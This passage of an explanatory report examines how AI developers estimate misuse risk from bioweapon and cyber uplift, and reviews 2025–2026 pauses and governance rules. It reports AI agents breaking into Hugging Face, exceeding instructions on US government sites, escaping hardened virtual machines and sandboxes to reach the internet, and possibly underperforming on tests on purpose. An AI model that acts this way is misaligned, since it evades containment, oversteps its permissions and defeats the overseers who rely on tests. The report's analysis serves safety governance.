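Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so people who learn to use the models well may gain more than these novices did. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

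*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews Anthropic's own trials. Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores for laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, both below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as its warning level. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful.

The trials were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues add that a model might recognise a test and do worse on purpose.

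### What experts expect

Someone has to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic, because a trial can't measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

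The median expert estimated the chance at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the second case, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to defeat and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

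Most survey respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey.

That gave the experts' conditional forecast an accidental test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later asked 77 forecasters and experts a very similar question. If the earlier group had predicted people's views correctly, the median answer should have been about 1.5%, but it was still 0.3%. These were different people, and they may not have known about o3's result. Even so, people may change their minds much less than they expect to.

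The 77 respondents disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their answers also covered accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory, so even a perfect forecast would not give the risk of misuse alone.

Parry and colleagues had also asked the forecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. People known for accurate forecasts had a median of 16%, still three times the actual figure.

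Of the 65 people who gave a second estimate of the risk after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates were also closer together than before, but they had seen each other's forecasts, and people can agree on a wrong answer.

### Multiplying the steps of a cyberattack

For cyberattacks, modellers can break the problem into parts and look for evidence on each. Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of attack. Their most detailed model covers gangs of about ten people who use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. As in the invented example, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage.

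They first estimated the harm without AI. Their estimate of the number of gangs shows how much guesswork this involved. They started with about 700 groups that carry out ransomware attacks, then assumed that about 200 were the right size and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size. They then used survey figures for the share that both lock and steal files and the share that break in through software flaws. That left ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

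Each gang made about 200 attempts a year. Multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, from breaking in to locking the files, gave a 6.4% chance that an attempt would succeed. Each success cost the victim about $815,000, mostly for recovery, so the gangs' victims lost about $102 million a year in total.

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change these inputs. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. For one input, an expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

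Because expert panels take weeks or months, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five kinds of expert. With the best AI of late 2025, these simulated experts put the total harm between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, with a most likely value of $103 million. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom.

The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. In two of the nine models, AI seemed to reduce the harm, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

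Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also underestimate the risk if the calculation leaves out alternative routes. Suppose a gang has a 30% chance of getting into a network by tricking an employee and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If it can try both, and the two are independent, its chance of getting in is 44%. A model that includes only one route will miss part of the risk, and that may be the part that AI increases most.

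### An estimate for all cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues used the same approach to estimate what would happen if anyone could use a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

They concluded that the model would add about $68 billion in damage a year. They compared this with the $1 billion that California law treats as catastrophic, although the law applies that figure to a single incident, not a year's total. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion came from common crimes such as phishing. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the damage from those crimes, the total would still be about $31 billion.

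Using the lowest baseline, $100 billion, would reduce the estimate to about $14 billion, which is still far over the $1 billion limit. But if the developer offered the model only to customers it had checked, the added harm would be under the limit with the middle baseline and could be over it with a baseline near the top of the range.

Anterola and colleagues therefore trust their conclusion about public access much more than the one about checked customers. But they chose most of the other inputs themselves, including how much AI would help each kind of criminal. If those inputs made the estimate 14 times too high, the conclusion about public access would no longer hold with the lowest baseline. The range in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model makes an error of that size plausible.

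They did not produce a figure for biological attacks. Nobody has observed how often people attempt sophisticated attacks of this kind, how often the attacks succeed or how many people they kill, so there would be nothing to check the figure against.

### Records of real misuse

Most victims of cybercrime never appear in official records. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) reported in *‘What a fool I was’* that recorded scam losses had reached $15.9 billion, while estimates of the yearly total exceeded $500 billion. The two figures may cover somewhat different crimes and countries, but a developer that relied on official complaints would still greatly underestimate the harm.

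Records can still help check a model. Murray and colleagues' figures for one type of gang implied that all ransomware groups collected a combined total of about $600 million a year, and the recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. The two figures are reasonably close, but the comparison tests only the estimate of ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in their model.

Developers also publish threat reports about criminals they have caught using their models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) draws on Anthropic's 2025 reports, which describe a quick shift from AI assisting individual hackers to AI agents carrying out multi-stage attacks. These reports are strong evidence that criminals can use AI in these ways outside a test.

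Developers' reports of misuse don't show how often it happens. A developer sees only its own users, so it misses anyone who has downloaded an open model or stolen a closed one. It usually can't tell what a criminal would have achieved without AI. If it bans twice as many accounts as it did last year, misuse may have doubled, or its monitoring may have improved.

A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by testing its own monitoring. Suppose it has 40 testers imitate criminals and catches 10 of them. If it catches real criminals equally often, 100 banned accounts would mean about 400 criminals. Real criminals may hide better than testers, so the true number could be higher, but 400 is a better estimate than 100.

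Past attacks also provide little evidence about disasters much larger than any so far. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be around 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid to date.

### When an estimate can decide a gate

The ranges for misuse are often too wide to fall entirely on one side of a limit. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, the range runs from about one-fourteenth of the middle estimate to about 14 times it. If the developer in the invented example had the same uncertainty, its estimate of $4.0 million per year after release would have a range of about $280,000 to $57 million. That range includes the developer's tolerance of $10 million, so the estimate would not show whether to release the model.

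With that much uncertainty, an estimate would clearly pass only if it were below about $700,000, and clearly fail only if it were above $140 million. The developer doubles every estimate as a margin of safety, but this is far too small. Doubling is enough only if the top of the range is at most four times the bottom.

For epidemics, the estimates are just as uncertain, but the limits people might choose vary even more than the estimates do. Koessler and colleagues compared regulators' limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and those limits differ by a factor of 100,000. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasts covered a factor of 200. A developer with a very strict limit can therefore tell whether the risk exceeds it, even from a poor estimate.

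The median expert expected AI that could match top virologists to multiply the risk of an epidemic by five. If a model did this, a forecaster who put the yearly risk without it at 0.005% would estimate that it adds a risk of 1 in 5,000 per year. A forecaster who put that risk at 1% would estimate an added risk of 1 in 25. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, both would decide against going ahead with the model. Even if safeguards removed 90% of the added risk, the remainder would still be twice the limit by the lower estimate.

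If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the two forecasters disagree about whether the risk exceeds it, and the developer must decide whose estimate to use. It should choose a rule for such cases before it has a model to sell.

A developer could avoid some of the uncertainty by limiting the percentage increase in harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* asks whether a threshold should be a 10% rise in cybercrime. A developer could check this limit without knowing the total damage. But 10% could mean anything from $10 billion to $100 billion, so nobody would know how much harm the limit allowed. If the total is $500 billion, the middle estimate, a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion.

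### Data that would narrow the ranges

The table uses the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware with the best AI of late 2025. The fourth column shows roughly how wide the 200-fold range would still be if the developer knew that input exactly, assuming the inputs are independent.

| Input | Low to high estimate | High divided by low | Remaining range | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
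| Number of gangs | 4 to 58 | 16 | 90-fold | Police and court records |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 to 588 | 8 | 130-fold | Security companies' counts of blocked attacks |
| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 34 | 50-fold | Records of failed attacks; trial break-ins with and without AI |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28m to $1.8m | 7 | 140-fold | Insurance claims |

The chance of success adds the most uncertainty, but knowing it exactly would still leave a 50-fold range. Knowing the number of gangs as well would reduce this to about 17-fold. Even then, the developer in the example would not have a clear answer for its $4.0 million estimate, so it would need better data on all four inputs.

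Some of this evidence is easy to collect. Anterola and colleagues use a test in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which could mean a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. If testers ran it 200 times and it succeeded 40 times, the range would be about 15% to 26%. The developer would then know how well the model did on the test, although a simulated network differs from a real company's.

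Evidence on safeguards is harder to get because companies hold most of it. Anterola and colleagues calculate that restricting access to the model would have to cut the added harm by about 98.5% to bring it below $1 billion a year. To check whether restrictions achieve this, auditors would need to know how often criminals pass identity checks, take over honest users' accounts and defeat the filters. Anterola and colleagues hope that incident reports required by European and Californian law will improve the estimates.

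Larger trials would help in biology. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6% success rate in Hong and colleagues' trial. It should also use current models and include people with some training. Anterola and colleagues particularly want estimates for the practical steps of an attack, because models already do well on tests of the knowledge involved.

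Even a dramatic trial result might not change the overall estimate much. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of novices without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That change is small compared with the 200-fold gap between the more and less worried forecasters. The two groups probably disagree mainly about things that a laboratory trial does not measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

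## What developers did when a limit came into play

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least nine decisions to restrict, delay or pause something because of the dangers of their models. The table lists them in date order.

| Date and developer | Trigger | Published threshold cited | What the company held back | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
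| May 2025, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons | Yes | Answers to dangerous requests | No end date |
| Mid-2025, OpenAI | Models close to the High threshold for biology | Yes | Answers to dangerous requests | No end date |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | No | General release | About two months, until a version with stronger filters |
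| July 2026, OpenAI | Its agents broke into another company | No | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, until it had tightened security and monitoring |
| Summer 2026, Anthropic | Claude's unauthorised actions during tests | No | Some training, and new product features | Reassigned staff had to meet security criteria first |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Astra might have Critical hacking ability | Yes | Some internal work, and release | 25 days, until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
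| September 2026, OpenAI | Unauthorised actions by its agents | No | Training of its latest models | At most four weeks, until it had cut training off from the internet |
| By November 2026, Anthropic | Filters against misuse not good enough | No | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Security and alignment below a new standard | No | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

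All three published thresholds describe abilities. Neither company is known to have compared a forecast of misuse with a stated risk tolerance in any of the nine cases.

### Biological weapons in 2025

Anthropic first used its Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold but could not rule this out.

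The protections included filters against requests about weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had both in place on the day of the release, so the threshold affected how the company released the model without delaying it, which is how a capability threshold is supposed to work.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic loosened the requirement so that Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Under the old wording, it would have had to show that its security could stop them, or hold Opus 4 back until it could. People outside Anthropic don't know whether it would have met that requirement, so they can't tell whether the release depended on the change.

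In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was adding. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology as a precaution.

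In June, OpenAI used a rough forecast to prepare for models it had not yet released. It predicted that they would reach a certain level of ability, but did not publish an estimate of how much harm people would do with them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although it had no published threshold for hacking that required this. It kept the model from the general public for longer than OpenAI later held back Astra, which may have crossed a published threshold. A company can evidently restrict a model without a rule requiring it, but outsiders then have no way to predict when it will do so again.

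Most users had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Next Web describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The delay gave the selected organisations a head start in finding and fixing flaws, and gave Anthropic time to work on its filters.

The US Commerce Department's cutoff, which The Next Web calls "the shutdown" and dates to 12 June, came three days after the release. Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough for a public release, but the government was worried enough about cyberattacks to overrule it. A published tolerance would have shown whether the two disagreed about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

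### OpenAI's two reasons to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so this was a failure of control rather than misuse. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows the main run, for two weeks.

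On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a misuse threshold, Critical hacking abilities. Its framework requires safeguards during development at that level. The next day, OpenAI announced the finding and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The rules covered isolated test environments, limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

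Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the delay is.

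This is the best evidence that a published limit can restrain a developer. OpenAI had described the ability in advance, found that a model might have it, and restricted its own work before it was certain that the model did. But the tests came after Astra had been built, and the company was still strengthening its security when it got the results, so a forecast before training would have given it more time.

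On 18 August, OpenAI still had many tasks involving Astra on hold, along with its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and the possible Critical rating, so there is no way to tell how much of the delay the misuse threshold caused.

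### The decision to release Astra

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. In another test, built from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had disclosed.

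In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". That was 25 days after it first announced that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI published part of its evidence. In a set of tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also had filters outside the model and stricter rules for accounts that looked risky, and it planned to limit access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

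These are substantial improvements, but a reader can't tell whether they were enough, because there is no figure for how much risk may remain. If the refusal rate had been 85%, OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion, or it might have waited. In the ransomware example, anyone who knew the developer's tolerance and estimates could have checked its results at the release gate.

OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and release. It applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra before revising the framework, whereas Anthropic had changed its security standard before releasing Opus 4.

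### Pauses over unauthorised actions

OpenAI halted training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the halt instead to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Neither Condon nor Lotz mentions a misuse threshold.

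OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition nobody else could check. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company resumed after barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain a program, and new routes to the internet.

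Anthropic had also paused some training over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the unauthorized actions happened in a test where models ran without their normal cyber safeguards. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned researchers from its main training runs to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria are harder to reinterpret under pressure than a promise to wait until the company feels confident.

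These pauses were about loss of control, so they do not show how a company would treat a forecast of misuse. They do weaken the argument that no company can stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI paused training twice in three months, and in November it still had one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. This is some evidence that a leading company can stay competitive after pauses of a few weeks, but little evidence about a pause of a year. The new barriers might also reduce misuse, because a training system with no internet connection is harder for an outside thief to reach.

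### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei set out several restraints at Anthropic. The company had different reasons for each, though some headlines reported them as a single pause on the next model.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because of concerns about misuse. It had found that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage that Johnson quotes. The pause delayed some launches and was to last until the filters improved, but Amodei gave no end date.

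Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model from November to January because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It mainly wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend.

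Better weight security helps prevent misuse, and it also stops a rival from getting an expensive model for free. Better alignment mainly reduces the danger that a model will act on its own. The delay is therefore only partly a response to misuse, and Amodei did not say how much of the six weeks each improvement needed.

Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow the process of AI models helping to build their successors, so it has little to do with misuse.

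Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Several senior leaders were among them. These moves leave fewer people to build models, but they make the delay more likely to produce better protections.

### Whether the November decisions followed a limit

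Anthropic's training delay was a training gate, because the company would not start the run until it met certain conditions. The delay also came at the right time, since Anthropic was improving its security before there were any new weights to steal. OpenAI's pauses in the summer affected models that already existed. The ransomware developer would have needed a delay like this if its yearly chance of theft had been 15% instead of 5%.

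But Amodei attributed the delay to a "higher standard" that Anthropic had recently adopted. The company did not present the delay as the result of a published threshold, or of the narrow promises to delay that remain in its policy. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and neither had any credible concern that one had occurred. A company can raise its standard without waiting for an accident, which made Anthropic more cautious in this case, but it can lower the standard just as freely.

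The release pause comes closer to comparing predicted misuse with a tolerance. Anthropic judged what protection more capable future models would need and found its filters inadequate. The ransomware developer could calculate how good its safeguards had to be because it had a forecast of the harm and a stated tolerance. Anthropic has published neither for these models, so outsiders won't know how good the filters must be for the pause to end.

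Amodei said that Anthropic might extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company will judge that progress itself.

### How much danger a six-week delay postpones

Anthropic is delaying one training run by six weeks while its other research continues. If its researchers find better training methods in that time, the delayed run can use them and make up much of the lost time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

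The same group expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A short wait can have more effect than a six-week training delay because the wait applies to each new model, while the training delay happens once. Gould and Bostock explain that the wait's effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

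Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because he was talking about the harm to Anthropic's competitive position, and a company can give up much of its lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

Neither estimate measures how much misuse the delay prevents. The forecasters were modelling AI that automates research and other work, and a model could help hackers long before it could do that. The work that Anthropic completes during the delay may also do more good than the delay itself. For example, the ransomware developer would have avoided about $0.9 million of expected harm by postponing its first release by six weeks, but it avoided $4.2 million a year by improving its safeguards and security between the first and second attempts.

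Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and had already planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", so they might be able to check the company's original schedule.

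The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do serious damage, or they cared more about other news. Either way, the company has less reason to claim that investors would never tolerate a delay.

### Decisions that nobody announced

A developer has little reason to announce that it decided against training a model. The announcement could reveal its plans to rivals, and it would have no product delay to explain to customers. A developer that exceeded its own limit and carried on would have even more reason to keep quiet. The nine cases of restraint therefore can't show how often developers keep to their limits, because the companies might have faced ten such decisions or a hundred.

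All nine cases came from two companies. Johnson notes that models from Google and Meta also escaped their test environments over the summer, but neither company appears in the table. Google and Meta may have decided they didn't need to pause, or may have paused without telling anyone.

None of the nine decisions has led a company to announce that it was abandoning a model. In the cases that have ended, the developer fixed something and went ahead, usually within two months. This may mean the protections worked, or that the companies set no limit strict enough to stop a model permanently. Without stated tolerances, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

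Companies could make the record more useful without revealing their plans by publishing each year how many proposed training runs and releases they reviewed, and how many they approved, delayed or cancelled. If a company reported that it reviewed 40 plans and approved every one on the first attempt, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether its limit was strict enough.

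## Who should set the tolerance and enforce it

When Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2025 and 2026, each company stood to lose money from the delay and also decided when its protections were good enough to end it. Setting and enforcing a tolerance involves choosing the limit, checking the developer's estimate against it, and stopping a developer that exceeds it. Someone other than the developer could take over some of these tasks.

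A developer knows its own models best and can change its rules quickly. Anthropic, for example, issued four versions of its policy between April and July 2026. But a developer also earns money from every model it approves.

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could set one limit for all its members, so that a careful company would not lose customers to a member with a looser limit. But the law might prevent the companies from agreeing on one. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful kinds of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

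Independent reviewers could check a developer's estimates without having a stake in the answer. Between 62% and 87% of experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), depending on the kind of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. However, a reviewer can't say whether a risk is acceptable until someone has set a limit, and can't stop a release unless the company or the law allows it.

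Only a government can stop a company that refuses to stop itself.

### Why the public might set the limit

In the ransomware example, the developer chose a tolerance of $10 million a year. The gangs' victims would pay that $10 million, while the developer would keep the revenue from the model. Nobody consulted the victims, and most of them would never have heard of the developer's policy.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI in general and argues that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, because the dangers are "risks to all of us". Food and drug companies don't have the final say on whether their products are safe, and Newman and colleagues see less and less reason to treat AI as an exception. They want governments, universities and civil society to help choose the thresholds and test models against them. They do not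 count industry groups as independent, because those groups get nearly all their money from the leading developers.

A public limit could also cover all developers together. Suppose six developers each release a model that adds $4 million of harm a year. If each compares its model with the last one released, all six stay within a $10 million tolerance, but together they add $24 million. A government could cap the total at $10 million. If it gave each developer an equal share of about $1.7 million, none of the six models would pass. If it let developers use up the total in order of release, and doubled the estimates as a margin of safety, the first model would pass and the second would fail, which would reward whichever company finished first.

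### What governments might get wrong

Amodei wants more regulation but also gives the case against it. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Congress can take several years to act, and by then models may be far more capable than the ones a bill was written for.

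The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for advanced models also worried about the lack of expertise. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said the EU's AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended paying well above normal government salaries, as Britain does. More funding can fix part of this problem, but a regulator will probably always know less about a new model than the people who built it.

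A government might also use its power for political reasons. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". A president who could block models might be harder on a critic's company than on a friend's. Amodei asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A limit published in advance would be one safeguard, because an official who blocked a model within the limit would have to explain why.

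Most of these objections concern the risk estimates. A developer knows far more than a minister about how well its model can break into a network, but it has no special knowledge of how much harm the public should accept. A legislature could set the tolerance and leave the estimates to specialists. Britain divides the work similarly for nuclear plants.

### The Oxford survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should choose the limits. The survey was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and an Oxford University research programme. The researchers invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of these 379 people took part in September and October 2024. Academia, government, business and civil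 society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter of the participants.

The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 people answered the question of who should set thresholds, and the table shows their average ratings.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
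| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts surveyed gave their lowest rating to leaving thresholds to AI companies alone. They were very worried about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay within them (1.44). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

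A panel would still need a way to choose a number. The experts gave almost equal, fairly weak support to setting risk limits by expert opinion (0.63), by comparison with limits in other industries (0.61) and by weighing costs against benefits (0.59). These methods could produce very different limits for the same model.

The survey gives little support for a training gate. Asked when someone should evaluate whether an AI system exceeds a threshold, the experts strongly favoured evaluation before release (1.46). They were less keen on evaluation during training (0.83), and least keen on it before training (0.46). But the question was about AI systems, and before training there is no system to evaluate. Some of the experts might have answered differently if asked about forecasts or plans.

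They were also evenly balanced, with an average of zero, on whether a company should be strictly barred from releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold. They strongly agreed that the company should examine such a model further before release (1.49). They preferred accredited outside organisations (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold.

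Participants who worked in business were less willing to involve the authorities. Their average answer was 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else, on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. Only about a fifth of participants worked in business, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Schuett and colleagues urge caution about all of these results. They never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. More than half of the people invited did not take part. The answers also date from 2024, before any company had restricted a model for coming close to a published threshold.

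### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable models, including the risk that people will use them for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. These rules normally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Developers don't have to follow it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

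A developer that signs the code must explain and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable levels of capability for each main risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. Estimates of risk are optional. The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for errors and takes into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

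The code also requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". The ransomware developer could therefore comply with the code using its $10 million tolerance, and a rival could comply without giving any figures. Each company sets its own limit, and the AI Office sees the reasons for it.

Measure 4.2 comes close to requiring the comparison in the first NIST draft. A developer may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further. However, the code requires a full assessment only before release. During development, the developer need only run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training computation.

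Some duties begin before training ends. The security requirements apply throughout a model's life, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk. Developers normally plan training computation in advance, so they may have to give this notice before training starts or soon afterwards.

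An early draft of the code was stricter. It would have required developers to notify the EU two weeks before they started training, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Officials would have had a short time to ask questions before any model weights existed that could be stolen.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and recall them. It could use these powers to enforce a release gate, at least for hosted models. They are much less useful for a training gate, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It is unclear how far the Commission could enforce the code's commitment about development against a company that had not yet released the model.

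### What American states require

In the United States, the binding rules come from three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they review their protections before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident.

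SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer that breaks its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will not release a model with more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe" could be fined for exceeding that limit. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" protections.

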